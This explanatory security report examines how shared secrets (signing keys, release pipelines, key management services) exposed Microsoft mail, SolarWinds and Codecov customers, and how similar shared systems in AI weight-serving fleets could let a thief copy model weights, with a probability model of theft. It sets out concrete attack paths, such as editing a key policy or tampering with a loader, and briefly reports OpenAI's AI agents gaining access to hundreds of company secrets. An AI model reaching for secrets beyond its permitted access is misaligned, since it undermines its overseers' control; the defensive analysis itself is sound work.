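Microsoft's mail service has a log, MailItemsAccessed, that can record access to the messages in a mailbox. In 2023 only customers with a premium licence could see it. The State Department had bought one, and its security staff had written their own alert rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", for the log.

The staff had used three years of experience with odd mailbox access to list every application that normally opened the department's mailboxes, then set alerts for unusual activity. The June 2023 alerts could have had an innocent explanation, and the same rule had raised false alarms before. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the staff rated the event as moderate but investigated it anyway.

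CISA later imitated the intruders' downloads, using tokens it generated itself because it did not have the stolen key. It concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. The log could therefore have exposed the group at other victims too, but few if any of them had paid for it. Buying the log would not have been enough without analysing it, and the Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to.

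### An alert about a phone

In late November 2020, a FireEye security system flagged that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive sign-in codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. He called this one a "severity-zero alert" at first, according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. Staff asked the employee and learned that they had not registered a new phone.

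More than 100 FireEye employees investigated the breach, and they pursued almost every other lead on how the intruders had entered before examining one of the company's Orion servers. They then decompiled the Orion software, turning the finished program back into code people can read. An executive at Mandiant, FireEye's incident response arm, said the team looked through 50,000 lines of code, according to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December and published ways to detect it the next day.

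FireEye found the backdoor because the intruders made a visible change to an employee's account, and because it had the staff to take apart another company's product. Most Orion customers could not have done the same. Mandia said the victims did not know they had been compromised until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes a Wired report that the US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic in late May 2020 between an unfamiliar system and a server running a trial version of Orion. The department asked Mandiant to help determine whether someone had hacked the server, and also brought in Microsoft, but the scale of the breach was not apparent. Mandiant already belonged to FireEye, so the company that exposed the backdoor in December had been asked to investigate a sign of it half a year earlier.

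SolarWinds also searched its support records and found two past customer inquiries that may have concerned the backdoor. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies but had not found the cause. SolarWinds did not name that customer, but the inquiry sounds like the Justice Department's case. The second inquiry came in November 2020.

### Why forgeries and tampered updates pass inspection

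A service that receives a token checks its signature and fields, and a competent forger gets both right. CISA's detection guide, *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs*, notes that the accounts named in the forged SAML tokens belonged to real users, so only their behaviour could look wrong. Even that may look normal because, as Reiner points out, an intruder who can impersonate anyone will choose a user who often does whatever the intruder wants to do next.

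Some forgers carelessly leave anomalies in their tokens. Microsoft detected some in tokens signed with customers' own certificates during the SolarWinds campaign, and Reiner suggests looking for unusually long lifetimes. A more general method is to compare the identity provider's log with the log of the service being accessed. Suppose, with invented times, that the identity provider at Maria's shipping firm recorded issuing tokens to her at 09:02 and 13:10, while the mail service recorded sign-ins in her name at 09:02, 13:10 and 15:47. All three sign-ins look valid in the mail log, but the identity provider has no record of issuing a token for the last one, so that token was probably forged.

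This comparison requires both logs, and different companies may hold them. In 2023 Microsoft ran both the identity provider and the mail service, so the State Department could not have compared its sign-ins with Microsoft's record of issued tokens. If a firm runs its own identity provider, an intruder who controls that server may be able to alter its log.

Some cloud companies put private data into the tokens they issue, so they can detect a forged token that lacks it, at least until the forger notices the data and copies it. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the 2023 intrusion by itself if it had checked for tokens that its own software would not have produced.

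In July 2026, Mandiant still considered forging SAML tokens with a stolen signing key one of the most effective ways to attack Microsoft identity systems, according to *The ‘Ghost’ in the Database* (Mathew, 2026).

Tampered software updates can be similarly hard to detect. The altered Orion file carried SolarWinds' genuine signature, and after installation the backdoor's traffic imitated Orion's own, according to CISA. Comparing the file's hash with that of the finished release would not have revealed the tampering, because the intruders had changed the file before SolarWinds released it.

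The intruder at Codecov changed the script after release, in the storage that customers downloaded it from, but did not change the correct hash that Codecov published on GitHub. On 1 April 2021, a customer computed the hash of the downloaded script, saw that it didn't match the published one, and emailed Codecov. Any customer could have made this check in the preceding two months, but Codecov admitted that it had never fully documented how.

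### What missing logs prevented

The State Department's alert led Microsoft to the forged tokens, but Microsoft lacked the logs to determine when or how the group had stolen the key. Microsoft dated the first access to the mail to 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that the group may have started earlier, since the standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days. When the State Department first detected the intrusion, such logs would have reached back only to 16 May, close to the date of the earliest known access.

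The Commerce Department had not bought the premium licence. Microsoft told it on 23 June that the group had taken data on 21 June. Audit logs that Microsoft supplied later showed access as early as 6 June. Microsoft switched on the fuller logging for Commerce, but this could record only new activity. Although Microsoft also shared parts of its own data, Commerce still could not fully assess the intrusion.

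British victims lacked the fuller logs too, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. The number of emails the group took from British organisations is unknown. The Centre also spent the first two days of its investigation collecting phones and other devices, because Microsoft's early advice had led it to suspect that the group was stealing tokens from those devices.

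The Board proposes that cloud companies log all access to their identity systems and to any private keys stored there, and analyse these logs continuously. It also proposes that they keep the logs while a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. For some valuable logs, the Board suggests at least ten years.

The stolen Microsoft key shows why the start date for two years of log retention matters. The key's certificate expired in April 2021, so two years from then would have ended in April 2023, two months before the State Department's alert. But services accepted the key's signatures until June 2023, and starting the two years then would have preserved the logs until mid-2025. The later start date is more useful because a thief can exploit a key for as long as any service trusts it.

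The Board recommends that cloud companies log every access to customers' data, including their own access, provide the logs without extra charge and keep them for at least six months by default. Six months of logs would have covered the known mail intrusion of 2023, but not an intrusion as long as the SolarWinds campaign. An Orion customer who learned of the backdoor in mid-December 2020 could have looked back only to mid-June, after the last tampered release had gone out.

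### Withdrawing the Microsoft key

The Board's review is inconsistent about whether Microsoft discovered the misuse of the stolen key before revoking it. Its timeline states that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June 2023, but the review also states that Microsoft discovered on or about 26 June that the group was signing tokens with it. Another passage states that Microsoft identified the key before revoking it.

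According to CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), Microsoft first blocked tokens signed with the key and then replaced the key. Microsoft might have blocked some suspicious tokens on 24 June before it understood what they were, but neither document records this. The Board also reports that the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Six weeks from 15 May is 26 June, which slightly favours the later date, though the group may have started earlier or the Board may have rounded the figure.

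The archived lists of trusted keys that Wiz examined still included the key's public half on 27 June, so outside applications that relied on the list may have accepted forged tokens for some days after Microsoft's mail service began rejecting them.

Between 24 June and 3 July, Microsoft took several steps to shut the group out:

- It ended trust in the key and cleared related cached data in other systems. The group had already exchanged forged tokens for access tokens, which might otherwise have continued to work.
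- It changed the mail service to block the method that the group had used to obtain new tokens.
- It corrected the flaw that let a consumer key open enterprise mail.
- It replaced other consumer and enterprise signing keys, and issued the new ones from systems that it considered safer. This was a sensible precaution, since Microsoft did not know whether the group had taken more than one.
- It improved its monitoring for suspicious activity in its identity systems.

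Almost immediately, the group began phishing to get back into the mailboxes it had lost. Microsoft took this as a sign that revocation had worked. It is good evidence, because a group with another working key would have had little reason to phish the same people, but it does not rule out a second key that the group was saving for other targets.

Revocation also helped the investigators. Microsoft's identity system was no longer signing anything with the key, so any token signed with it had to be a forgery. The group's failed attempts to make new tokens with the revoked key helped Microsoft identify the targeted accounts.

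Microsoft could do most of this without any action by the victims, but informing them was harder. Some told the FBI that they had ignored Microsoft's warnings, suspecting they were spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed it without using the link, though a new password does not stop forged tokens. He learned what had happened from the FBI a month later.

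Revoking the key did not recover the 60,000 emails taken from the State Department, and it would not recover copied model weights either.

### The cost of revoking SolarWinds' certificate

FireEye found a feature in the Orion backdoor that could make it stop running. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy used this "kill switch" to disable the backdoor on many networks at once. Mandia acknowledged that this did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a victim's network, so each victim still had to replace stolen keys and remove credentials the intruders had added. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* warns that the intruders had set up ways back in that were hard to detect.

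On 8 March 2021, twelve weeks after FireEye's warning, the issuing authority revoked the certificate used to sign SolarWinds' tampered releases. N-able's *Digital Certificate Revocation Date Change* (2020), a notice for customers of SolarWinds' products for IT contractors, had announced an extension of the deadline for those products.

The delay probably gave customers time to prepare, because SolarWinds had used the same certificate to sign many products with no known backdoor, including database tools, remote-support software and free utilities. SolarWinds (2021) told customers that it had rebuilt these products and signed them with new certificates. Customers then had to upgrade or reinstall them, or risk having their own security software block them.

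Revoking the certificate achieved little against the backdoor. Its main benefit was to stop new installations of the bad releases, because operating systems would refuse to install software signed with the old certificate. A copy already on a server might keep running as before. Revocation also didn't take a key away from the intruders, because they had never needed one.

### Secrets that each customer had to replace

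Codecov revoked the storage key that the intruder had used and replaced all its production keys. This ended the tampering, but customers' stolen secrets still worked, and Codecov could not cancel credentials that other companies had issued. Each customer had to replace its own secrets.

Customers also started revoking their secrets late, because Codecov took two weeks to disclose the tampering. Codecov said it spent that time investigating and coordinating with federal investigators so that it could give customers accurate information. During those two weeks, the thief could use secrets that their owners did not know were stolen.

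Replacing a secret requires knowing where it is used. Codecov found it hard to work out when each of its own keys had been created, which systems used it and how to revoke it, so it built a tool to keep track. Microsoft had only one key to withdraw, whereas in the earlier invented example 1,000 firms lost four secrets each. If they replaced 99% of those 4,000 secrets, the thief would still have 40 that worked.

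Nearly five months after the March 2026 theft, Kevin Beaumont said that some of the stolen keys were still valid, according to 24tv.ua, although affected organisations had publicly claimed to have replaced all of them. The article gives no number, so it is unclear whether these were rare oversights or a large share of the stolen keys.

The suppliers made the same mistake. Aqua did not fully replace its credentials, and LiteLLM did not revoke its master key. Each failure led to a further attack, although both companies had noticed the exposure in time to prevent it.

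Even prompt replacement may come after a thief's first use of a secret. In October 2026, someone tested the stolen Amazon Bedrock keys within half an hour. Heavy use began only days later, so an owner who replaced a key within a day would have avoided nearly all of the charges. But if a thief copies files at the first sign-in, replacing the secret afterwards is too late to prevent the theft.

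## What the sites of a weight-serving fleet share

Model weights are files, so a thief who copies them at the first sign-in has no need to come back. Suppose an AI developer has trained a model whose weights fill two terabytes and serves it from 20 sites (the numbers are invented). The sites may be thousands of kilometres apart, but their servers all get the weights through the same few systems.

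Developers publish little about how their own fleets do this. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out one design in some detail. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, wrote it with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In confidential inference, protected hardware computes a model's answers and keeps the weights hidden even from the machine's owner. The paper is a reference design for how a fleet could handle weights and does not describe Anthropic's own fleet.

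### From the training store to a chip's memory

Weights normally come out of training unencrypted. The developer's engineers encrypt them with a data key, a random number typically 32 bytes long. They then encrypt the data key under a master key, which stays in a key management service, a central system that stores keys and controls which machines may use them. When a server starts, the service has to decrypt only the 32-byte data key instead of two terabytes of weights. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because nobody can read them without the data key.

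When a server at one of the 20 sites starts up, it goes through these steps:

1. The deployment software, which decides what every server in the fleet runs, starts a loader program. The developer's release pipeline built that program, and all the sites run the same one.
2. The loader copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key from storage. The sites read from one storage account, or from copies of it that the same administrators manage.
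3. The server proves what it is. In an ordinary fleet, it presents a credential from an identity provider that all the sites trust. In the reference design, it presents an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware about the software it is running. The attestation includes the public half of a temporary key pair that the server has just made.
4. The key management service checks the proof against its policy, a list of who may use the master key. It then decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the server's temporary public key, and sends it back.
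5. The loader recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and puts them in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model.

The toy numbers from the sign-in example show why programs that relay the message in step 4 can't read the data key. Suppose the server's temporary public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and the data key is 4. The service raises 4 to the power 3 to get 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31, which is all that a program in between sees. The server raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4, which is the data key.

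Chips need decrypted weights to run a model, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Every site therefore holds decrypted weights for as long as it serves users. Cohere, another AI developer, explains on its *Security Model* page that the company supplying a conventional server can read anything in the server's memory. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt the weights themselves and keep them in private memory. With others, the weights may travel unencrypted from the main processor to the accelerator.

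### Using the master key without stealing it

A good key management service never releases the master key, so a thief can't copy it the way Storm-0558 somehow copied Microsoft's signing key. The thief instead needs permission to use the key through the service. But the service will decrypt a data key for anyone its policy allows, just as SolarWinds' signing system signed whatever the build server gave it.

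Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over an administrator's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud company. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, finds the master key that protects them, and edits the policy to add themselves. The service then decrypts the data key on request, so the intruder gets the whole model without entering any of the 20 sites.

A developer could avoid this by running its own key management service on its own machine. The servers would then have to reach it over an outside network, and building such a service securely is hard. The developer could also run the service inside the protected hardware next to the model, so that the key never leaves that hardware. Some of this hardware has no permanent storage for a key, which makes the engineering even harder.

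For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load weights. That would suit a model on a few servers, but in a large fleet some server is probably restarting at any hour, so the service would seldom be offline.

Out-of-date permissions are a danger too. If engineers retire a flawed version of the loader but leave it in the policy, an intruder can run the old version, exploit the flaw and obtain the decrypted weights. Microsoft made a similar mistake when it left a key on its public list for two years after the key's certificate expired.

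### The shared systems and what each would give a thief

The table lists the systems on which all 20 sites depend, including the store from which their copies come.

| What the sites share | What a thief would gain | Earlier case it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Master key | The means to decrypt the data key, and with it any copy of the encrypted weights | Microsoft's signing key, which opened mail at many organisations |
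| Key management service | Data keys for every model whose keys it holds | Northflank, which told customers to assume that intruders had decrypted all their stored variables |
| Identity provider | Tokens in the name of an administrator, or of a server allowed to load weights | The forged sign-ins of the SolarWinds campaign |
| Release pipeline | The thief's own code inside the loader at every site | The Orion update, and LiteLLM version 1.107.0, which the company's own pipeline built and signed for an attacker |
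| Deployment software | Control over which program each server runs | Orion itself, which had wide privileges on the networks it managed |
| Administrators' accounts | Power to edit the key policy, read the storage or change what the servers run | The LiteLLM owner's token, which gave access to every repository |
| Outside software that runs the model | Control of any server with an unpatched flaw | NEAR AI, which had to patch SGLang on all its servers |
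| Training store and backups | Weights that nobody has encrypted yet | Qubole's customers, whose stored files intruders downloaded |

Some of these would not be enough alone. A thief who has the master key still needs the encrypted weights, and one who has only the encrypted weights needs a data key. But the thief can take the encrypted weights now and wait years for a way to decrypt them, such as a later break-in at the key management service. An administrator's account may give access to both the storage and the key policy, which makes it one of the most valuable items on the list.

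Control of the release pipeline would let a thief get the weights without stealing a key or an account. In the reference design, the attestation contains a hash of the loader, and the key management service compares it with the hash of the approved version. If an intruder tampers with the loader during the build, the developer may approve the tampered version and record its hash. The check then passes at every site, as the signature check did for Orion's customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target". They also point out that one loader can serve many models, so a tampered loader could expose all of a developer's models. The loader would still have to send terabytes out unnoticed, which is harder if the developer limits outgoing traffic.

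Developers' documents confirm that some of these shared systems exist. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger tier it applies to its more capable models, mentions single sign-on and a build pipeline that verifies signatures. It lists attacks on suppliers and on cloud systems among six main ways someone might steal weights. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a central service that handles staff requests for access to sensitive resources. More than one person must approve access to storage that contains weights, and that access expires after a set time. These rules make a single stolen account less useful, but an intruder who took over the central service might be able to grant access without following them.

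### Why separate keys do not limit the loss

A thief who copies the weights at any one of the developer's 20 sites gets the whole model, so they can target the site with the weakest defences. If the sites were mailboxes of equal size, breaking into one would yield only 5% of the mail.

Now suppose the developer gives every site its own master key, data key and encrypted copy of the weights. An intruder gains use of the Lisbon site's key and downloads the Lisbon copy. The other 19 keys are safe, but they protect the same two terabytes the intruder already has, so the weights are no more secret than if all 20 sites had used one key.

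Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers not to protect too many copies of a model with the same key, because a compromised key exposes everything it encrypted. For secrecy, though, exposing one copy is as bad as exposing them all. The advice is sounder for a key shared across different models. The paper also gives a technical reason that applies in both cases. Some encryption methods become less safe after one key has encrypted too much data, and weights are very large.

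Giving each site its own key has other benefits. The developer may be able to tell from the logs which site the thief came through, and can replace Lisbon's key without interrupting the other sites. A saboteur who destroys one key stops one site from loading the model instead of 20. Separate keys may also change how likely a theft is.

Giving each part of the model its own key would limit the loss from one stolen key. A large model usually runs on several accelerator chips, each holding a share of the weights. If eight chips hold an eighth each, a thief with one key gets an eighth of the weights, which isn't enough to run the model. But the group needs all eight shares to work, so an intruder who controls the loader for the whole group gets everything. The developer could put the shares at distant sites, but the chips exchange data constantly while computing an answer, so the distance would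 make the model very slow.

### Why nobody can revoke copied weights

When Microsoft withdrew the stolen key, it protected the emails that people had not yet written. The weights of a released model do not change, so once a thief has a full copy, replacing the keys protects only the next model the developer releases.

The developer's options after a theft depend on what the thief took. If the developer learns on Friday that someone downloaded the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key on Monday, it can still protect the weights as long as the thief has not decrypted the data key. It can re-encrypt its copy of the data key under a new master key and destroy the old master key. The thief's download is then useless unless someone finds another way to break the encryption.

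If the thief has already decrypted the data key, changing the master key doesn't help, because the data key still opens the thief's copy. The developer can encrypt all two terabytes again with a new data key, but that locks the thief out of only the developer's files, not the stolen copy.

A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring and safeguards, which Anthropic gives as a central reason for guarding weights.

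Separate sites offer more protection against an intruder who wants to alter the weights. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) lists deliberate, malicious modification of a model's weights, along with theft, as a "critical safety incident". An altered file affects only the sites that load it. If each site had its own storage and keys, tampering with the Lisbon copy would change the answers from only one of the 20 sites, and the developer could restore that copy from another site.

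### Clouds that host several developers' models

A developer often has other companies serve its model as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists four places where customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model: Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic's own service. A thief would need to copy the weights from only one of them to have the whole model.

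These clouds also host other developers' models. A single Bedrock endpoint, the address that receives requests, serves OpenAI's GPT models, Claude and several open models. If one secret gave access to all of these models' weights, a single theft could expose the weights of several competing companies.

According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock has one deployment account for each model developer in each Region, AWS's term for a group of data centres in one area. An account is a separate compartment of the cloud with its own permissions. After a developer delivers a model, Bedrock copies the developer's software into these accounts. Bedrock's team owns and runs the accounts, and developers have no access to them, so a thief should not be able to enter them with a developer's stolen credentials.

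Suppose a cloud arranged in this way hosts three developers' models in four Regions, which makes 12 accounts. (The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the intruder can read the weights in any account within reach.)

| What the intruder controls | Accounts within reach | Developers who lose their weights |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 1 | 1 |
| One developer's accounts in every Region | 4 | 1 |
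| Software that all accounts in one Region run | 3 | 3 |
| Software that all 12 accounts run | 12 | 3 |

Keeping developers in separate accounts limits the damage, since an intruder in one account gets only that developer's models. Spreading a model across Regions does nothing for secrecy, because each Region that serves it needs all of its weights. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, Bedrock can also send a customer's request to another Region, either within the same part of the world or anywhere in the world. Popular models therefore have to be present in many Regions.

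The accounts do share software. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says all Bedrock models run on Mantle, the engine that computes their answers. A tampered update to Mantle could in principle reach every developer's accounts.

AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes machines that no AWS employee can sign in to, because AWS has left out the sign-in tools. Bedrock runs a software update only if it has a valid signature, and the services that handle weights carry attestations from a security chip. Removing sign-in closes a route that intruders used at Vercel, where they started from an employee's account. The signature check would stop an outsider's update, but an update that an intruder inserted into AWS's own build process might carry a genuine signature.

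AWS's central promise about Mantle is that its staff cannot access customer data (requests and answers). Its only statement about weights is that the services handling them are attested. AWS does not say, in describing either Mantle or the deployment accounts, whether each developer has its own master key or whether updates go to one Region at a time. Staggered updates could let AWS catch a bad one before it reached every Region, but a developer's weights could still be stolen from the first.

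Isolation between customers has failed on other AI platforms. At Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, the Wiz team broke out of its containers and reached other customers' private models without starting with a stolen credential. Bedrock's separate accounts may well be a stronger barrier than those containers, but outsiders cannot inspect how AWS runs them.

Anthropic says it requires outside hosts to apply controls equivalent to its own, including code review by several people, logical separation and approval before anyone can access deployed models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disputes that Anthropic meets its own standard for protecting weights on cloud partners' servers. Outsiders would find the dispute hard to settle because neither Anthropic nor its partners have published enough about those servers.

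Developers can also depend on the same outside supplier without sharing a cloud. Cohere's encrypted hosting service uses Intel Trust Authority to check its servers' attestations, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. If several developers rely on one attestation service, an intruder who can make it approve a false server may be able to obtain keys from all of them. NVIDIA has proposed a design for running private models on customers' premises while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. This would put complete copies of the weights in many buildings that the developer doesn't guard, and their safety would depend largely on one chip maker's protections.

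### RAND's 2024 report and later work

Much current thinking about weight theft goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. The report examines what is needed to protect weights from attackers of different strengths. It identifies 38 distinct methods of attack and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. The methods fall into nine categories, including the compromise of existing credentials, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

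The two highest levels, SL4 and SL5, are for models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and are meant to withstand state-sponsored groups. At these levels, RAND requires that the keys that encrypt the weights stay inside protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively rules out an ordinary cloud key management service, the most convenient of the options they consider. Ruling it out would also prevent an administrator from decrypting the weights by editing a policy. The two documents are not fully independent, since Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, heads Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

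Anthropic's policy of February 2026 still refers to RAND's scale, naming SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's own protections aimed lower at that time. Its *Risk Report* says that they should stop most criminals and corporate spies, but that stopping states with previously unknown methods of attack would take more investment than the company had yet made. The protections are meant for intruders like TeamPCP, the criminal group suspected of the Trivy attack, but probably not for the groups behind the SolarWinds and Microsoft intrusions.

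Confidential inference may also spread because it keeps users' requests private. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, another LessWrong post, gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027. A thief would then have to break the protections on users' requests to get the weights. The forecast is one writer's, and the companies could launch such systems for some users while still running other copies of a model on unprotected hardware.

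### What developers have not disclosed

The public documents describe types of control but give little detail about the layout that determines how much one stolen secret would expose. Anthropic's lists of controls omit how many master keys protect a model and which systems its own service shares with its cloud partners. Anthropic also removed some details of its approval system for access to weights from the published *Risk Report*, citing public safety. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced stricter security for its Astra model, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", but didn't describe these measures. This secrecy makes an intruder's work harder, but it also stops customers and researchers from checking whether supposedly separate sites depend on one key.

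The documents are changing quickly. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), progress in AI systems' hacking ability led to changes throughout Anthropic's next risk report, including its appendix on weight security.

No company that builds the most capable models appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights through a shared secret. The closest case is Fireworks AI, but the weights exposed there belonged to its customers and were probably versions of open models.

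Other reports can be mistaken for accounts of weight theft. In July 2026, senior US officials accused Chinese companies of "stealing" American models, but Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* explains that they meant distillation. The next month, International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents had gained access to hundreds of secrets in the company's systems. This does not show that anyone copied weights, though a theft of weights could start with this kind of access.

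The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that none has occurred. Copying leaves the original weights in place and the service running normally, so users would notice nothing. The developer might also miss the theft if it lacked the right logs, or might discover it and keep quiet for commercial reasons.

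## The probability of theft when sites share a secret

Every site in a weight-serving fleet holds the whole model, so a developer that wants to keep its weights secret must keep the chance of theft from any site low. Sharing a key among the sites can raise that chance by giving a thief one more way in, or lower it if one well-guarded key service replaces twenty poorly guarded ones. A short formula separates the two effects. The worked examples use invented probabilities because no developer appears to have published measured ones.

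### Shared and local causes

Suppose that each site has a chance p of losing the weights in a given year through causes of its own, such as a dishonest technician. Suppose also that there is a chance q of theft through something all the sites share, such as the master key or the release pipeline. The fleet gets through the year only if the shared cause does not occur and every site also escapes its local causes. If these events are independent, meaning that one of them does not change the chance of another, their chances multiply. The fleet avoids the shared cause with chance 1 − q, and n sites all escape their local causes with chance (1 − p)^n. The rest is the chance of at least one theft:

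1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

If p = 0.2% and q = 1%, a single site stays safe with probability 0.99 × 0.998, or about 98.8%, so the chance of theft is about 1.2%. The table gives this chance for larger fleets and shows how much halving either risk reduces it.

| Sites | Local causes alone | Both causes | Both, with q halved | Both, with p halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
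| 10 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |

In a fleet of five sites, the shared risk and the local risk contribute about equally to the total probability of theft. In a smaller fleet, the developer gains more by protecting the shared secret than by protecting each site. In a fleet of fifty, halving the local risk nearly halves the total, while halving the shared risk hardly changes it.

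Closing sites reduces only the local part of the risk. A developer that goes from fifty sites to one cuts its yearly risk from 10.4% to 1.2%, but it can't get below the shared risk q of 1% by closing sites, because the last site still depends on the shared secret.

The risk also grows the longer the developer has to keep the same weights secret. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft across fifty sites is 28%.

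In practice, some sites are safer than others. Suppose that nine of ten sites have a local risk of 0.1% and the tenth has 1.1%. The fleet's combined local risk is still about 2%, but the developer can remove more than half of it by closing the tenth site.

### What goes into the shared risk

A thief who obtains the shared secret may still face other barriers, so q is the chance that somebody steals the secret or gains use of it, multiplied by the chance that the remaining barriers then fail. If the first chance is 4% and the second is 25%, q is 1%. In 2023, Storm-0558 needed both a stolen key and a flaw in how the mail system checked tokens to open enterprise mail.

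The second probability must be the chance that the barriers fail against a thief who already has the secret. Barriers that stop three quarters of ordinary intruders may stop only a quarter of the groups able to steal a master key. If the chance of failure is 75% instead of 25%, q is 3%. This chance can also change after the theft, because a thief can keep a stolen secret until a software update somewhere removes the barrier that made it useless.

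When a fleet depends on several shared systems, their risks add up. If there are eight, each with a 0.125% chance of leading to a theft, q is about 1%. Removing one lowers q only to 0.87%.

So far q has been the same for any number of sites, which holds if the remaining barrier is in one place, or if it fails at every site or at none. If each site instead has its own barrier, with a separate 25% chance of failing against a thief who has the shared secret, then q grows with the number of sites. At ten sites, the thief can try every barrier, and the chance that at least one fails is 94%. The shared risk then rises from 1% at one site to 3.8% at ten, and the total risk at ten sites is 5.7% instead of 3.0%.

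Reliability engineers use a model with the same structure. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, a report for the US nuclear industry, describes the model W. E. Vesely proposed, in which each component fails at its own steady rate and an occasional "common cause shock" can hit the whole system. Each component independently fails or survives the shock.

### The beta factor

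Nuclear plants keep several backup generators and pumps so that a single failure doesn't stop the cooling. A common-mode failure, also called a common-cause failure, can disable several of them at once.

Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick's handbook *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) sorts the links behind common cause failures into functional, spatial and human ones. Two pumps may share a power supply, stand in the same room, or depend on the same maintenance crew. A fire that destroyed one of the French cloud company OVHcloud's data centres in 2021 revealed a spatial link, because some customers had backups in that building (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026, *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*). In a fleet that serves model weights, a shared key service is a functional link, and one team of administrators for all sites is a human one.

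K. N. Fleming, a co-author of the handbook, had earlier proposed a simple way to quantify the shared risk, the beta-factor model, in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). The model starts from the total risk r of a single component and assigns a fraction β of it to causes that disable all the components together. The shared risk is then βr, and each component's local risk is (1 − β)r.

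For a fleet of 20 sites, each with a total risk of 1% a year, these values go into the earlier formula as q and p:

| β | Shared risk | Local risk per site | At least one site loses its weights | All 20 sites do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 18.2% | 10^-40 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 16.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

More sharing lowers the chance of at least one theft. The average number of sites breached each year is the same in every row, about 20 × 1%, or 0.2. With no sharing, breaches are spread out, so about 18 years in 100 contain at least one. When everything is shared, all 20 sites are breached in the same year, once in a century. Because the copies are identical, the developer loses no more when all 20 are stolen than when one is.

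Reactor engineers have the opposite concern. A plant can survive the loss of three generators if the fourth runs, so they worry about all of them failing together (the last column), which sharing makes much more likely. Weights stay secret only if no site fails, so a design rule that suits reactors can be wrong for protecting weights.

### Whether a real shared key lowers the risk

The table holds each site's total risk at 1%, so any increase in shared risk is matched by an equal decrease in local risk. The bottom row therefore applies only if technicians cannot be corrupted and local servers have no flaws. A developer who gives 20 existing sites a shared key does not automatically remove those local risks.

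Suppose the 20 sites share nothing and each has a local risk of 1%, so the chance of at least one theft is 18.2%. If the developer adds a shared key with its own 1% risk and the local risks stay the same, the chance rises to 19.0%.

If the key belongs to a central service with skilled staff, and the sites no longer store long-lived keys that local staff could copy, the local risk at each site might halve to 0.5%. The total would then fall to 10.4%, even with the added 1% risk from the shared service. The service's yearly risk would have to reach about 9.6% to bring the total back to its original level.

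The second outcome requires a large cut in local risk, but a key service can't protect the decrypted weights in the chips at each site. If the central service lowered local risk only from 1% to 0.96%, the fleet would be slightly worse off.

### Twenty different models

Suppose the 20 sites belong to a cloud company and each holds a different developer's model. The average loss is 0.2 models a year at every value of β, but the chance of losing all 20 in the same year rises from 10^-40 with no sharing to about 0.1% when a tenth of the risk is shared.

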